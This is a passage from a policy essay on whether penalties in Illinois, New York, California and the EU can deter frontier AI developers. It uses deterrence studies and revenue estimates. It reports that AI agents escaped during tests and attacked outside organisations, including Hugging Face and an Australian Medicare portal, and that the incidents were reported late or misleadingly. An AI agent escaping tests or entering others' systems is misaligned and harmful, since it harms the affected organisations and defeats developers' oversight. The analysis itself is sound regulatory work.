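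Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. They may have agreed with its duties, but the fines gave them little reason to object. At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning.

Europe's maximum fine grows with the company, but with a delay, because it is a percentage of turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate at over $20 billion in 2025. The company was growing quickly, so its revenue that year must have been lower, and a fine imposed in 2026 could hardly have exceeded $600 million. At a run rate of $70 billion, that is about three days of revenue, instead of the eleven it would be if the percentage applied to current revenue. If the Commission decides a case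 in 2027, it can presumably use the much larger turnover of 2026.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with investors but few customers could therefore face a fine larger than its annual sales. New York's main penalties do not apply to such a laboratory because its revenue is too low.

### What losing a model costs

A company may lose far more if an official takes its model off the market. In May 2026 Anthropic stated a revenue run rate of $47 billion a year. If a model that earned a tenth of this went offline for 18 days, the length of June's export controls on Fable, the company would lose about $230 million in revenue. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that the run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July. At that level the same withdrawal would cost about $320 million.

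These figures are too high for Fable itself, because it had been on sale for only three days when the controls began and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. The figures are a better guide to what a developer would lose if a model its customers already depended on became unavailable.

The EU has made this kind of loss a formal sanction. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with particular incidents.

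A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $22 million a day if it were shut out of that market. After 55 days, it would have lost as much as the maximum fine. The Commission is likely to hesitate to order a withdrawal because this would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model. Even so, a small chance of withdrawal can outweigh a much larger chance of a small fine. A 1% chance of losing $230 million costs a company $2.3 million on average, while a 10% chance of a $1 million fine costs it $100,000.

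### What deters companies in other industries

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that reviews social policies. It covers about a hundred studies of new laws, punishments, inspections and combinations of these. Most measures had small effects when used alone, and these were often indistinguishable from no effect. Combinations worked best, and regular inspections that included some education or cooperation looked more promising than punishment alone.

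The underlying studies vary in quality, and few randomly assigned companies to a treatment. Regulators tend to punish companies after an unusually bad year, and these companies would probably improve the next year anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of the punishment.

One study avoids this problem. California's workplace safety agency had randomly picked some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that the agency could have picked but did not. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspectors could impose fines, so the study measures the combined effect of inspections and possible fines.

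Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties became less effective over time in American factories. Federal inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% in the early 1980s, 11% around 1990 and only 1% in the mid-1990s.

A fine can also influence companies that did not pay it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by 217 American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Their managers had evidently come to think they were more likely to be fined themselves. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

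The first successful case against a frontier developer could have a similar effect on the others, since there are so few that every board would hear about it within a day. But the mills responded only because the fine was worth avoiding. Even if every developer believed that New York would catch every breach, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, while the developer in the earlier example saves $77 million by skipping a test.

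Frontier developers have faced little inspection so far. The Illinois audits have not started yet, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that few auditors are likely to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced her new enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring staff. The unit cannot bring a case under the RAISE Act before January 2027. California's Attorney General can already bring cases under SB 53, but he has not publicly acted on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

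Several of Illinois's rules should raise p. Developers must send incident reports to the Attorney General as well as to the state's emergency agency. In New York the reports go to DIGIT, which only has to consider passing them on. Fines in Illinois go into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, which gives the office a reason to pursue them. Large developers must also offer safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

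The European Commission has done the most. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

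The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

In further questions sent on 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and which of these incidents had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission was asking for more because it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the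 companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

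Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, a requirement that would have little effect if nothing that happened during development counted. OpenAI can also argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. That argument does not help a company that gave a misleading answer in November, after the power took effect.

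Even a strong case could take years. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

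Politics could also lower p. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and the Commission would risk harming its relations with Washington if it imposed a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. In August, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Campbell review gives this approach some support, but only if inspections accompany the dialogue.

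A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the company, then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. An FTC case would therefore cost a developer little at first, beyond lawyers' fees and any changes the order required.

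### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had entered a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. New York's act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, but the deadline would probably not have applied even if the act had been in force, because an agent's entry into somebody else's system does not by itself count as one.

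California's definition of an incident is similarly narrow, and developers have 15 days to report one unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both states, developers report to a state office, which has no duty to inform a foreign government. The European code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but they report it to the AI Office in Brussels.

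On these facts, the expected state fine for notifying Australia late was close to zero, and a maximum fine a thousand times higher would not have changed that. A duty to notify the organisation whose system an agent has entered would do more. That organisation has the most urgent need to know, and is more likely than a distant regulator to realise that a notification is late.

### Can small fines work through publicity?

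Defenders of small fines can argue that the publicity matters more than the amount. The best evidence comes from Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). From 2009, the American workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. He calculated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement.

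Those employers had workers and unions nearby who could read the story and put pressure on them. A frontier developer's employees could do the same, and more effectively, because they are hard to replace. But the people at risk from its models are mostly strangers to the company, and research on share prices suggests that this makes a large difference.

Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, so publicity can explain almost none of the loss. Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that for companies that falsified their accounts, the loss of reputation cost more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined. Investors and customers punish a company that has cheated them, but they care much less about harm to third parties. Publicity should therefore deter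 a developer from lying to its customers about security more than from skipping a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons.

OpenAI's recent growth is further evidence of this. Its reported revenue run rate rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to near $70 billion in late September, soon after the public learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two figures come from different reports and may not be comparable, and revenue might have grown faster without the scandal. Still, there is no sign that customers left in large numbers. The publicity had more effect on officials, some of whom first heard of the incidents through the press.

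### Repeat penalties and later lawsuits

An attorney general could also combine many small penalties. New York would need the maximum fine for 27 separate violations to reach the $77 million that the developer saved by skipping its test. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company ignores its framework for a month while running three models, an attorney general could claim a violation for each model or each day, and the company would reply that it made one decision. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this argument for some of its duties by setting a daily penalty.

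Lawsuits can cost far more than any of these fines, as Massey Energy's settlement with its investors did, but they usually follow a disaster. A company deciding whether to skip a test therefore has to multiply that loss by the chance of a disaster. If skipping the test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion, its expected loss is $20 million, well below the $77 million it saves. Society may lose much more than $20 billion, but the company's assets limit what it has to pay.

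Penalties for repeat violations can be large if the law allows it. Facebook accepted an FTC order about users' privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. Its share price rose on the day the press reported the settlement, perhaps because investors had feared something worse. New York's legislature could make a second violation similarly expensive by replacing the $3 million limit with a percentage of revenue. A first fine of 13 minutes' revenue would then serve as a warning that the next could be weeks of revenue.
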